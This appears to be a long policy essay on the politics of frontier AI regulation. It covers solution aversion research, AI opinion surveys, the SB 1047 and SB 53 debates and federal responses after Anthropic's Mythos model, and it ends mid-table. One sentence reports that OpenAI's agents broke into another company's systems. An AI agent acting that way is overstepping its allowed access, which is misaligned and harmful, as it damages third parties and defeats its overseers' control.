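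The same evidence of higher risk would give 1a3orn more reason to fear rules that waste safety work or drive research abroad. It would not answer Howard's objection to licensing either, because that objection already assumes very powerful AI. Ngo's response would depend on whether he is more afraid of tyranny or of governments handling alignment incompetently. A higher risk from AI makes a given chance of tyranny easier to accept, but it also makes government incompetence at alignment much worse.

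## Whether views on regulation shape risk estimates

People may judge a rule before they judge the danger it addresses. Testing an objection by raising the objector's risk estimate assumes the opposite order. Someone who hates the idea of a licensing office has a reason to hope that AI is safe, and may find the arguments for its safety more convincing than they deserve. Psychologists call this solution aversion, which means doubting a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. If it is common, better evidence of the danger will persuade fewer opponents than it should, because the dislike that lowered their estimate will also lead them to dismiss the evidence.

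### Experiments on climate change and crime

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested the idea in four studies. In one, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, then evaluated a policy response. Some evaluated government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others evaluated a free-market policy, such as green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was a free-market one. The type of policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

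The two psychologists found the same habit among liberals. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

Each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. If the climate experiment was the largest and half its participants were Republicans, split evenly between the two remedies, each group had 47 people and the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 15 to 50 points. An experiment of that size would also fail to detect a true gap of 20 points about half the time, so the effects that small experiments do detect tend to be overestimates.

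The result could also reflect distrust of the source. A Republican who reads a temperature forecast alongside a proposal for a carbon tax may conclude that the forecast comes from a campaigner for carbon taxes and trust it less, which is fairly sensible if campaigners exaggerate. The reported comparison is between two remedies, so we can't tell whether the tax lowered belief or the market remedy raised it.

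Nobody seems to have repeated the Duke experiments on a large scale, and some related findings have failed replication attempts. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2026 to reproduce the finding that conservatives are more receptive to environmental appeals that draw on conservative values. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* describes a failure to reproduce the finding that conservatives respond better to comparisons with the past than with the future. Both tested the wording of an appeal rather than the remedy, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on one small study from 2014.

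A larger experiment, reported in Stoetzer and Zimmermann's *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (2024), tested 4,000 American adults for a related kind of self-deception. It found no evidence that motivated reasoning explains why so many people deny human responsibility for climate change. The experiment didn't test dislike of a particular policy, so solution aversion could still be real. But people seem less prone to believe what suits them than the Duke figures suggest.

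Ordinary surveys can't show whether beliefs about a risk shape views on regulation or the reverse. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for a carbon tax or for cap-and-trade, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. The link was stronger among the 433 Republicans than among the 458 Democrats. Van Boven and his colleagues noted that the cause could run either way, since opposing climate policy may make people doubt climate change.

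One way to find out is to change people's beliefs and see whether their policy views follow. In the experiment in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, researchers told people how far scientists agree. Belief in climate change rose, at least for a while, but people did not become more likely to say that policy action was warranted or to donate money to the cause. Many also doubted what the researchers told them about scientists' views. So a campaign that raises risk estimates may leave policy views where they were. (Some of those people may simply have thought that the policies wouldn't work, which is a view about r.)

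### Values and unfamiliar technologies

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has a broader theory, called cultural cognition, that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. Under this theory, someone who prizes private enterprise will be slower to accept that a product is dangerous than someone who distrusts big companies and dislikes inequality, partly because accepting it would justify restrictions on business.

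Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), using a technology that few people had opinions about. They asked about 1,800 Americans whether the benefits of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, would outweigh its risks. Some answered straight away, while others first read a short, balanced account of possible benefits and risks. Among those who read nothing, people with different values gave similar answers. Among those who read the account, people with individualist and hierarchical values mostly said the benefits would outweigh the risks, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values mostly said the opposite.

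In the early 2020s, many people had heard of AI but few had a settled view of its dangers, which was roughly the case with nanotechnology in 2009. If Kahan is right, the public should divide by values as it learns more about AI, with free-market conservatives seeing less danger and egalitarians seeing more. Values would then shape the risk estimates of people who support rules as well as those who oppose them.

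### Two surveys about AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated, on seven-point scales, whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society and whether it requires regulation. Average support for regulation was 5.28, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40.

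The two political scientists then compared people who were alike in age, education, income, country and their views on several other questions. Those who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Left–right ideology and trust in government made no statistically significant difference.

That 0.63 gap is real but modest, similar to the gaps between the most and least educated (0.66) and between high and low earners (0.62). People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity supported regulation least, scoring 0.21 below the optimists. Many people evidently think AI is a great opportunity and also want rules for it.

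In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger link between fear and policy views in a summer 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They also found that trust in government did matter. The table compares the two surveys. A correlation of 1 means two answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such connection.

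| | Lundgren and Tallberg | Bullock and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | Whether AI is an opportunity or a risk | Four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction |
| Policy | Whether AI requires regulation | Whether to slow AI development, and whether to ban the most advanced AI |
| Correlation between the two | 0.11 | 0.60 for slowing, 0.64 for banning |
| Trust in government | Confidence in the national government | Trust in governments as part of the AI system, and belief that they can regulate AI |
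| Effect of that trust, other things equal | None detectable | Small and positive |

The policy questions probably explain much of the difference in correlation. An optimist can easily agree that AI "requires regulation", since that might mean a privacy law, but is unlikely to want to slow it down. The American survey also measured fear and policy views mostly by asking whether people agreed with statements. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which inflates a correlation. In the seven-country survey, 39% of respondents failed an attention check, and careless answers tend to weaken a correlation.

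We can also use correlations to estimate how many people hold combinations of views that public debate ignores. Suppose we divide people at the middle on both questions, and their answers follow the usual bell-shaped pattern. With a correlation of 0.60, the strongest in these surveys, about 30% of people would either fear AI more than most and support rules less than most, or the reverse. With a correlation of 0.11, about 46% would. People in these mixed groups may still favour some regulation.

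Trust in government is harder to interpret. Americans who trusted governments more were less keen to slow AI down (a raw correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust AI and the companies that make it. The relationship turned positive only when Bullock and colleagues compared people with equal trust in AI and its makers. Even then, a typical-sized increase in trust in government went with only about a sixth of a typical-sized increase in support for slowing AI, compared with about half for perceived risk. The figure for trust fell to about a twelfth when the researchers used only the direct question about trust and dropped the two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

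So what matters may be whether people think officials can do the job, which is closer to r in the break-even formula than to general confidence in a government. Lundgren and Tallberg asked only about general confidence. They found that people with more of it more strongly preferred governments over technology firms to make the rules. Trust in government may therefore affect whom people want to write the rules more than whether they want any.

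The two surveys offer a rough check on solution aversion, though neither team set out to test it. In both, people who distrusted the government saw more danger in AI (the correlations between trust and perceived risk were −0.26 and −0.31). Solution aversion would lead them to see less, because people who dislike government action would play down the danger. In the seven-country survey, people who preferred private ownership and self-reliance were also slightly more likely than others to call AI a risk. Respondents to that survey were told it was research on regulating AI, so they knew that regulation was the likely remedy.

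This is decent evidence that solution aversion was not a major influence on ordinary people's views of AI up to December 2025. General suspicion could still be hiding a smaller effect, because people who distrust the government often distrust technology companies too. The evidence also doesn't show that fear of AI causes support for rules. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, and a third factor, such as a general dislike of rapid change, could produce both the fear and the support. The two surveys also came before the incidents and public alarm of 2026, which may have made opinion more partisan.

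### Partisans, researchers and elites

Bullock and colleagues also asked Americans how liberal or conservative they were. Conservatives were somewhat more likely than liberals to support banning the most advanced AI, but ideology had no detectable connection with support for slowing development. When the researchers accounted for perceived risk and trust, the difference over bans shrank enough that it could have been due to chance. Conservatives had resisted the remedy for climate change, but in 2023 they were slightly more willing than liberals to accept the most drastic one for AI. The finding concerns ideology, not party membership, and predates the fight between the White House and state legislatures over who should regulate AI.

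AI specialists can also be optimistic about AI and still support regulation. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, experts were far more hopeful than the public about what AI will do. Yet more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate too little, and far fewer worried that it would go too far. Surveys of researchers' extinction estimates don't help much here, because we can't infer from a median estimate of 5% how many researchers want licensing, or whether those who do gave the higher estimates.

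Policymakers may differ from everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg identified an elite group of 1,632 respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. When choosing between pairs of hypothetical proposals, the full sample was about 12 percentage points more likely to choose one aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Compared with people who had none of the three advantages, the elite group had a preference for safety that was about 8 points weaker, but a preference for government over company rule-making that was about 9 points stronger. None of the proposals required a licence, so a member of Congress with all of these attitudes could vote either way on a licensing bill.

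### Stated reasons and real ones

The evidence about the few hundred people who argue about frontier AI rules for a living is mostly what they say about each other. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that his fellow libertarians have "mostly defaulted to denying" that catastrophic risks exist, and have played them down "in increasingly rococo ways" as the risks became clearer. He thinks denial is a bad strategy that gains a little time at best.

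Ball's accusation carries some weight because he is criticising his own side, although he names nobody and doesn't estimate how common the behaviour is. The word "strategy" also suggests that people knowingly play down a danger because admitting it would help the other side, whereas people affected by solution aversion believe what they say. Denial isn't universal, since Frazier at Cato accepts that the risks are real.

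Solution aversion could explain Ball's views too. He accepts the danger of misuse, for which he has a remedy he likes, and doubts the danger of extinction, for which the usual remedies are the pauses and bans he opposes. But someone who only followed the evidence might reach the same views, because AI systems have already shown skill at cyberattacks but have never caused an extinction. We can't tell from his opinions alone which explanation is right.

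Some people who worry about AI suspect that opponents of regulation hide their real reasons. In one online debate about a proposal for a powerful AI regulator, critics said they expected foolish rules, an opaque bureaucracy and regulatory capture. One participant found these complaints reasonable but doubted that they were the critics' main reasons, because the critics also thought that AI doom wasn't much of a problem.

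The participant quoted a parable about a factory owner who wants to build on a wetland. The local environmental group opposes the factory, but the deciding authority may consider only the welfare of birds. So the two sides argue about whether a gas from the factory makes birds unhappy, although neither cares much about the answer. Their conflict over the land looks like a scientific disagreement, and everyone ends up knowing less about birds.

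The parable describes some arguments about AI well, but people who complain about bureaucracy because they think the risk is low aren't necessarily arguing in bad faith. Under the break-even formula, someone who puts the risk at 20% needs the hypothetical $100 billion rule to remove just over 1% of that risk, while someone who puts it at 1% needs the rule to remove more than 20%. So a person who thinks the danger is small has an honest reason to look harder for flaws in the rule.

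Another participant replied that a flaw in a policy is still a flaw whatever the critic's motives. But the real reason matters to anyone trying to change the critic's mind, because fixing the flaw won't win over someone who opposes the policy for another reason. One way to find out is to ask opponents in advance what risk estimate, or what evidence that a rule works, would make them support it. If their own estimate later reaches the figure they named and they raise a new objection, their risk estimate was probably not the real reason.

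### Suspicion of supporters

Supporters of rules have the same temptations. A critic in that debate complained that campaigners with high risk estimates almost always played down the side effects of their proposals when they mentioned them, and wrote introductions to the subject meant to persuade. Kahan's theory predicts that someone who already wants to restrict technology companies can find a high risk estimate convenient. The participant who suspected the opponents admitted that supporters also had an incentive to understate the drawbacks.

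Some supporters of regulation openly advise their own side to lead with reasons other than the ones that moved them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The team therefore recommends campaigning on everyday harms to create "policy demand" for measures that reduce AI risks. It addresses readers in the AI safety community as people who were moved to act by "early warnings of mortal danger".

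Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike any they have experienced. They contrast this with the public response to the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Searches for "AI regulation" rose from close to zero when the press reported such cases. They add that vivid stories of present harm help raise the issue "regardless of how common they may be".

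Following this advice isn't lying, because harm to children and lost jobs are real, and it only means choosing which of several true reasons to mention first. But the stated reason would differ from the real one, which is the fault this participant suspected in opponents. The advice may also produce the wrong law, since a rule that protects teenagers from chatbots does nothing to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Tabarrok complained that senators turned a warning about extinction into a worry about jobs, and this advice would encourage them to do that.

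It also affects how to read polls. People persuaded by such a campaign will tell a pollster that AI needs regulation, even though their estimate of the risk of catastrophe hasn't risen. If that estimate later fell, they would still support regulation, just as a libertarian would still oppose it if his own estimate rose.

An experiment modelled on the Duke research could test both sides for solution aversion. Researchers would give everyone the same evidence about AI catastrophe, vary only the proposed remedy, and then ask how likely catastrophe is. Neither the seven-country survey nor the message test can detect solution aversion. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposed rules but asked about the danger beforehand, and Trippenbach and colleagues were measuring which messages mobilise people.

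For free-market conservatives, the remedies could be a federal licensing office and compulsory insurance. For supporters of strict rules, they could be the same licensing office and a plan to hand all advanced AI to the military, a plan many of them would hate. If the supporters' risk estimates fell when the remedy was the military, their views of the remedy would be affecting their estimates too. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points in the share of people who accept the danger would take about 400 people for each remedy in each group, or about 1,600 in all. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed more people than that in each of their countries.

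## What opponents said and did as AI became more capable, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has run that experiment, but the years from 2023 to 2026 offer a rougher test. In that time AI models became able to find and exploit serious software flaws, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. People who opposed frontier AI rules because they thought the danger was small should have softened their opposition as this evidence came in, while those with other reasons had less cause to.

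Opponents can soften for other reasons, though. A politician may be following voters, or the new bill may be milder than the old one. So the most useful cases are those in which one person or company judged the same kind of rule at two different times.

### What SB 1047 required

Many opponents of California's SB 1047 put their reasons in writing. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

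The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of these models that were fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million. A state agency could change the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

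The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included as much damage done by a model acting with little human supervision, if a person would have committed a crime by doing the same. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere.

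Before training such a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. It would have to publish the protocol, with trade secrets blacked out if necessary. Before release, it would have to run the tests and take reasonable care to add safeguards, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

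If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, ten times those in the Illinois law of 2026, and they would have been higher for larger models.

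*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. Each developer judged its own models, but the Attorney General could ask a court for an order against a developer before any harm had happened, which gave the state something close to a power to block models.

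### Six opponents and their reasons

The bill's opponents were responding to different versions of it. Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote against it before legislators amended it heavily in mid-August 2024. OpenAI, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and Newsom gave their reasons afterwards.

| Opponent | Low risk | Liberty | Cost | Wrong regulator or method |
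| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Shares the aim of safe development | – | Burden on open models and small firms | **Main reason:** nobody has agreed on the tests |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Calls the aim laudable | Freedom to research and publish before a product goes on sale | **Main reason:** lawyers, audits and liability for start-ups | New state office has too much discretion; existing law is enough |
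| Li | – | – | **Main reason:** harm to open models, universities and small firms | Arbitrary threshold; ignores bias and deepfakes |
| OpenAI | Supports the focus on safety | – | Engineers and companies may leave California | **Main reason:** a federal matter |
| Ng | Calls the harms "hypothetical" | – | Legal bills, especially for open models | **Main reason:** regulate uses, not technology |
| Newsom | Rejects the idea that there is no problem | – | Could curtail innovation | **Main reason:** size is a poor measure of danger |

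Only Ng came close to arguing that the risk was low. In *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (TIME, 2024), he urged Newsom to ignore "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms", but he mostly argued that lawmakers should regulate what people do with AI. He wrote that the maker of an electric motor can't guarantee that nobody will put it in a guided bomb, so it makes more sense to regulate products that use motors, such as blenders, than the motors themselves. The comparison is partly fair, but the bill asked developers for reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and it also covered models that do damage while acting on their own, which motors don't.

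The other opponents accepted that there was something to prevent. Newsom said he disagreed with people who say "there's no problem here to solve." The Nation (2024) pointed out that every company likely to fall under the bill, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, believed or claimed to believe that its best models might soon pose such risks.

Anyone lobbying a senator has reason to praise his aims, so these letters are weak evidence of what the writers privately thought. But a higher risk estimate would have resolved very few of the objections they stated.

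Andreessen Horowitz (2024), whose funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made the longest argument about cost. The firm expected the thresholds to cover start-ups soon, because the computing power used to train new models was growing about fourfold a year. It cited the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" weaker than today's phones. This is a good argument against thresholds based only on the number of operations. But SB 1047 covered a model only if it also cost more than $100 million, so the bill would have stopped covering training runs once their cost fell below that amount. The firm answered that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but a start-up can raise that much without spending it all on training one model.

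Several of its other complaints were out of date within weeks. It had objected to a sworn statement about risk that could expose executives to prosecution for perjury, and to a new Frontier Model Division with wide powers. The August amendments removed the perjury clause and the division. It had also objected to a standard of "reasonable assurance" that the bill barely defined, to a requirement that developers be able to shut down models they no longer controlled, and to competitors being able to obtain audit reports through public records requests. The bill that passed required "reasonable care" instead, limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, and exempted audit reports from public records law.

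The shutdown duty was also Li's main worry in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024). She feared that programmers would stop building on open models if somebody could delete them at any time. The bill's final wording addressed most of that fear, because the duty didn't cover copies outside the developer's control, such as those other people had downloaded. Her warning about universities was weaker from the start, since she accepted that academic models fell below the threshold. Fortune (2024) noted that her start-up had raised $230 million, but readers can check her claim about the shutdown duty against the bill's text, whatever her motives.

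Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill's benefits were "essentially nil" because making bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. In the break-even formula, this means r is close to zero. Dean Ball, who had himself opposed SB 1047, mocked this argument a year later on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying "the terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing them". Criminal law can't undo a pandemic, and someone planning mass murder is unlikely to fear prison much.

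Liberty was a small part of opponents' case. Andreessen Horowitz raised constitutional objections, but they were mostly about vague wording and one state's power to regulate business in other states.

OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons of mass destruction are a federal matter, and that states would dilute scarce expertise by competing with federal agencies for staff. It listed three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. It described them as supporting the federal AI Safety Institute, widening access to research computing and training workers, none of which would impose requirements on developers.

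In 2024, Meta raised a good objection to the method of a California AI bill, which it said created "a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Agreed tests were still scarce in 2026, when four large companies began drafting a way to score attacks on a model's safeguards.

Newsom (2024) argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected to applying strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this explanation disingenuous in *Sad times for AI safety*. Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement from his office that Newsom was faulting the bill for doing both too little and too much.

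Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later supports the critics. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. A small but dangerous model is therefore even less likely to fall under SB 53 than under SB 1047. If the threshold had been his decisive reason for vetoing SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

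Legislators had removed liability for catastrophic harm, the provision that companies had fought hardest. The expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto, with Li as a leading member, recommended much of what he had just rejected but said little about liability. His defenders can reply that he asked for evidence and got it, and that a rule covering the wrong models does less damage if it only requires companies to publish information.

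### Anthropic's letter

On 21 August 2024, the same day that OpenAI wrote about SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain. Anthropic liked that the bill would require companies to be honest about their safety plans, and that the quality of a plan would affect a company's liability if something went wrong. It also liked that both provisions would push companies to invest in the young science of reducing AI risk.

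Both companies would have had to comply, and both accepted that the danger was real. They also agreed that national security is in principle the federal government's responsibility. Anthropic backed a state law anyway because it doubted that Congress would act in time. So far, Congress has not passed a law on frontier models.

Anthropic objected to the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred, a state agency's power to set binding rules for auditors, and the short deadlines for incident reports. It also blamed the bill's supporters for much of the opposition, because they had noticed too late how much collateral damage their drafts would do.

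The letter contains two dated forecasts, which makes it unusually easy to check. Anthropic expected AI to become capable of serious misuse in cyberattacks and biology "in as little as 1-3 years", meaning between August 2025 and August 2027. In April 2026, its Mythos model was able to find major software vulnerabilities. The forecast therefore came true for hacking, although it was only about what AI could do, and Anthropic built the model that fulfilled it.

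Anthropic's other forecast was that detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. In June 2026, about two months before the two-to-three-year window opened, Amodei called for mandatory tests like those for aeroplanes. By November he wanted the government to be able to block a release. Anthropic, which had objected to enforcement before harm occurred, now wanted much more of it.

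This is the clearest change in the record, because it concerns the same kind of rule and Anthropic had said beforehand what might change its mind. Two things count against taking it at face value. The date arrived, but it is harder to say that the condition about established best practices was met. Anthropic had also become one of the industry's leaders, so it could bear the fixed costs of regulation more easily than in 2024.

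### Dean Ball and the reasoning models

Ball first attacked SB 1047 in February 2024, about a day after its text appeared, in an article called "California's effort to strangle AI". His opposition softened as legislators amended the bill. By the end he thought there was a plausible case for it but was still moderately opposed. He was less confident than its supporters about what exactly the catastrophic risks were, thought the liability provisions were premature, and disliked any threshold based on computing power.

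About a month after the last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematical reasoning, was close. In September 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, without any new kind of architecture.

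Ball came to support SB 53, citing the pace of AI progress and a better understanding with people in AI safety. Both reasons are believable, and the first is close to what the test predicts. His view of how soon dangerous abilities would arrive had changed, but his estimate of the risk that a model turns on humanity by itself played little part. He still called those odds quite low, while giving an 80% to 90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years.

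He also still wanted to regulate late, because he thought early rules were hard to undo. Developers want models that keep learning after release, and he described two ways this might happen. A model might process far more text at once, and rules written for today's models would then still roughly fit. Or it might update its own weights as it works, and testing before release would then reveal much less about what it can do a month later. A legislator who writes detailed rules now has to guess which will happen.

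Ball does accept early government action when a threat is well defined, and his example is quantum computing. Mathematicians know that a large enough quantum computer would break today's encryption, so in his view governments were right to adopt new encryption standards in advance. He thinks parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity come close to being that well defined.

Ball's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that AI will always be changing too fast for anyone to get a clear view of it. He argued that waiting might mean acting too late, and that passing a rule early gives officials time to learn from it. Ball answered that being 60% or 70% confident in a forecast is enough for personal decisions but not for imposing a policy on millions of people. He was in effect counting the danger of locking in a mistake against the rule. That raises the risk estimate needed to justify ambitious rules but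 barely changes it for transparency rules. Wiblin's summary of the interview lists transparency and whistleblower protection among the measures Ball thinks would help in almost any future.

Ball's shift therefore partly reflects changes in the bill. He had already said on the Lawfare podcast, soon after the 2024 veto, that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". SB 53 kept that idea and dropped the liability provisions he disliked, but it also kept a computing threshold that he had tried to get removed. Whether he would now accept SB 1047 is unknown.

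Ball said he originally took up AI policy to defend open models because he feared that a few companies would become too powerful. In public, he mostly argued that open models were good for innovation, since people would understand that argument at the time. Both were real reasons, but anyone who read only his articles would have underestimated how much the fear of concentrated power motivated him. Other opponents' public arguments may also understate some of their motives.

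### Sam Altman and OpenAI

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. His proposals went well beyond SB 1047, yet OpenAI opposed that bill the following year. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the "frantic pushback" came from AI leaders who had earlier called for regulation.

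OpenAI could say that it had always wanted a federal regulator, and its 2024 letter is consistent with that. The letter also cited existing federal action, above all President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. If OpenAI had opposed a state law because the federal government was already acting, the revocation should have made it more open to state laws.

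In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a European-style system in which companies need prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". That August, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked readers to imagine the Space Race if California had "tangled" its aerospace industry in state regulations. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

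That request would have saved some duplicate paperwork. But the European code doesn't require companies to publish their safety frameworks in full, and publication was the main point of SB 53. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", Transformer reported.

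Altman's support for licensing fell between 2023 and 2025, while AI became much more capable. A low risk estimate can't easily explain this, unless he became less worried as the models improved. Politics and business explain it better. The White House had turned against regulation. OpenAI also had few close competitors in early 2023, when licensing would have burdened newcomers more than OpenAI. By 2025 it was competing with several American companies and strong Chinese ones.

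In September 2026 Altman changed direction again and backed Amodei's call to slow down, Axios reported in December. He was not following the White House this time, because Trump spent September dismissing fears of AI. He may have been responding to the alarm that followed the summer's incidents, or to the fact that a company loses less by slowing down if its rivals do too. However, he could back a slowdown and still think it disastrous to require a licence or other prior approval. Amodei's scheme for outside evaluators was still voluntary in September, and Altman's November memo with Brockman called for shared limits on AI capabilities.

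### The Trump administration and Mythos

Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in his first days back in office, and for more than a year his administration treated regulation mainly as a threat to innovation. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, for which Ball was the main staff writer, and a December 2025 order on national AI policy took the same approach, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

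Anthropic then introduced Mythos, but gave the model only to selected organisations because its ability to find software flaws would help attackers as much as defenders. Officials could expect other developers to match that ability before long, and not all of them would be as careful. White House officials drafted an order in response, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

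Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. He said he did not like "certain aspects". The draft would have asked developers to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump worried that this would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days.

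The order gave agencies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to devise a classified set of tests to identify "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify. Developers of those models may then give the government early access and work with it to choose which trusted partners get the model before everyone else. The order also directs agencies to strengthen government networks and prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking with AI.

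All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not specify what happens to a company that refuses, and Arnold & Porter suggest that agencies could use this omission to create incentives for taking part. Before the end of the month, officials had gone well beyond the order by restricting Fable and GPT-5.6.

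The length of the review mattered to Trump because a delay could reduce American companies' lead over their Chinese competitors. If that lead were six months, a 90-day delay would use up half of it and a 30-day delay a sixth. But the length may have mattered less than he thought, because a review reduces the lead only if it postpones the release. If officials test a model while the company is still doing its own tests, the delay is much shorter.

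The president's statements that autumn seem to contradict each other. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

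They fit together better if he treats extinction and hacking as separate dangers. He still dismisses extinction, but since Mythos his administration has plainly raised its estimate of the risk from hacking, and it now wants to see the most capable models before other people do. It still opposes licensing because its objection is mostly about China. An official who thinks licensing would give a hostile country the lead is making a claim about *a*, the new risk a rule creates, and that lead is more valuable when the technology is more dangerous. The administration may therefore see the case against licensing as stronger since Mythos, even though Mythos also persuaded officials to look at models before release.

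### Opponents who did not move

In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz and other opponents of SB 1047 warned that liability would stifle small companies. They also claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to prison when other people misused their products. SB 53 had no such liability and applied only to very large companies. The industry then complained about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in private meetings at Wiener's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a non-profit that backed the bill, said some of these people "are just never going to be happy".

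If someone objects to one feature of a bill, and then to another once the first is removed, the original objection was probably not decisive, though the complaints may all have been honest. A firm that invests in start-ups has a very high break-even estimate for almost any rule, so it can sincerely dislike each version for a different reason. The $50 million its founders gave to Leading the Future fits that reading. Nothing in their letter suggested that stronger evidence of danger would change their minds, and so far it hasn't.

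Some opponents of SB 1047 had called it an attempt by big AI companies to capture the regulator, and they held on to this claim even after OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, pointed out the companies' opposition and doubted that any opponent had ever admitted the mistake. The claim had some basis, since Elon Musk's company X.AI supported the bill and Anthropic came round to it. But most of the largest AI companies opposed it, which makes an industry plot unlikely.

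Yann LeCun's opposition rested partly on a low risk estimate. The incidents of 2026 didn't raise that estimate, so his case can't show whether opponents change their policy positions when they become more worried.

### Politics, new jobs and different bills

| Actor | Reason first given | Later position | What changed in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gavin Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047 because size is a poor measure of danger | Signed SB 53, which also uses size | A milder bill and a report from his own experts |
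| Dean Ball | Risks unclear, liability premature, wrong threshold | Backed SB 53 | Reasoning models, a milder bill, talks with its supporters |
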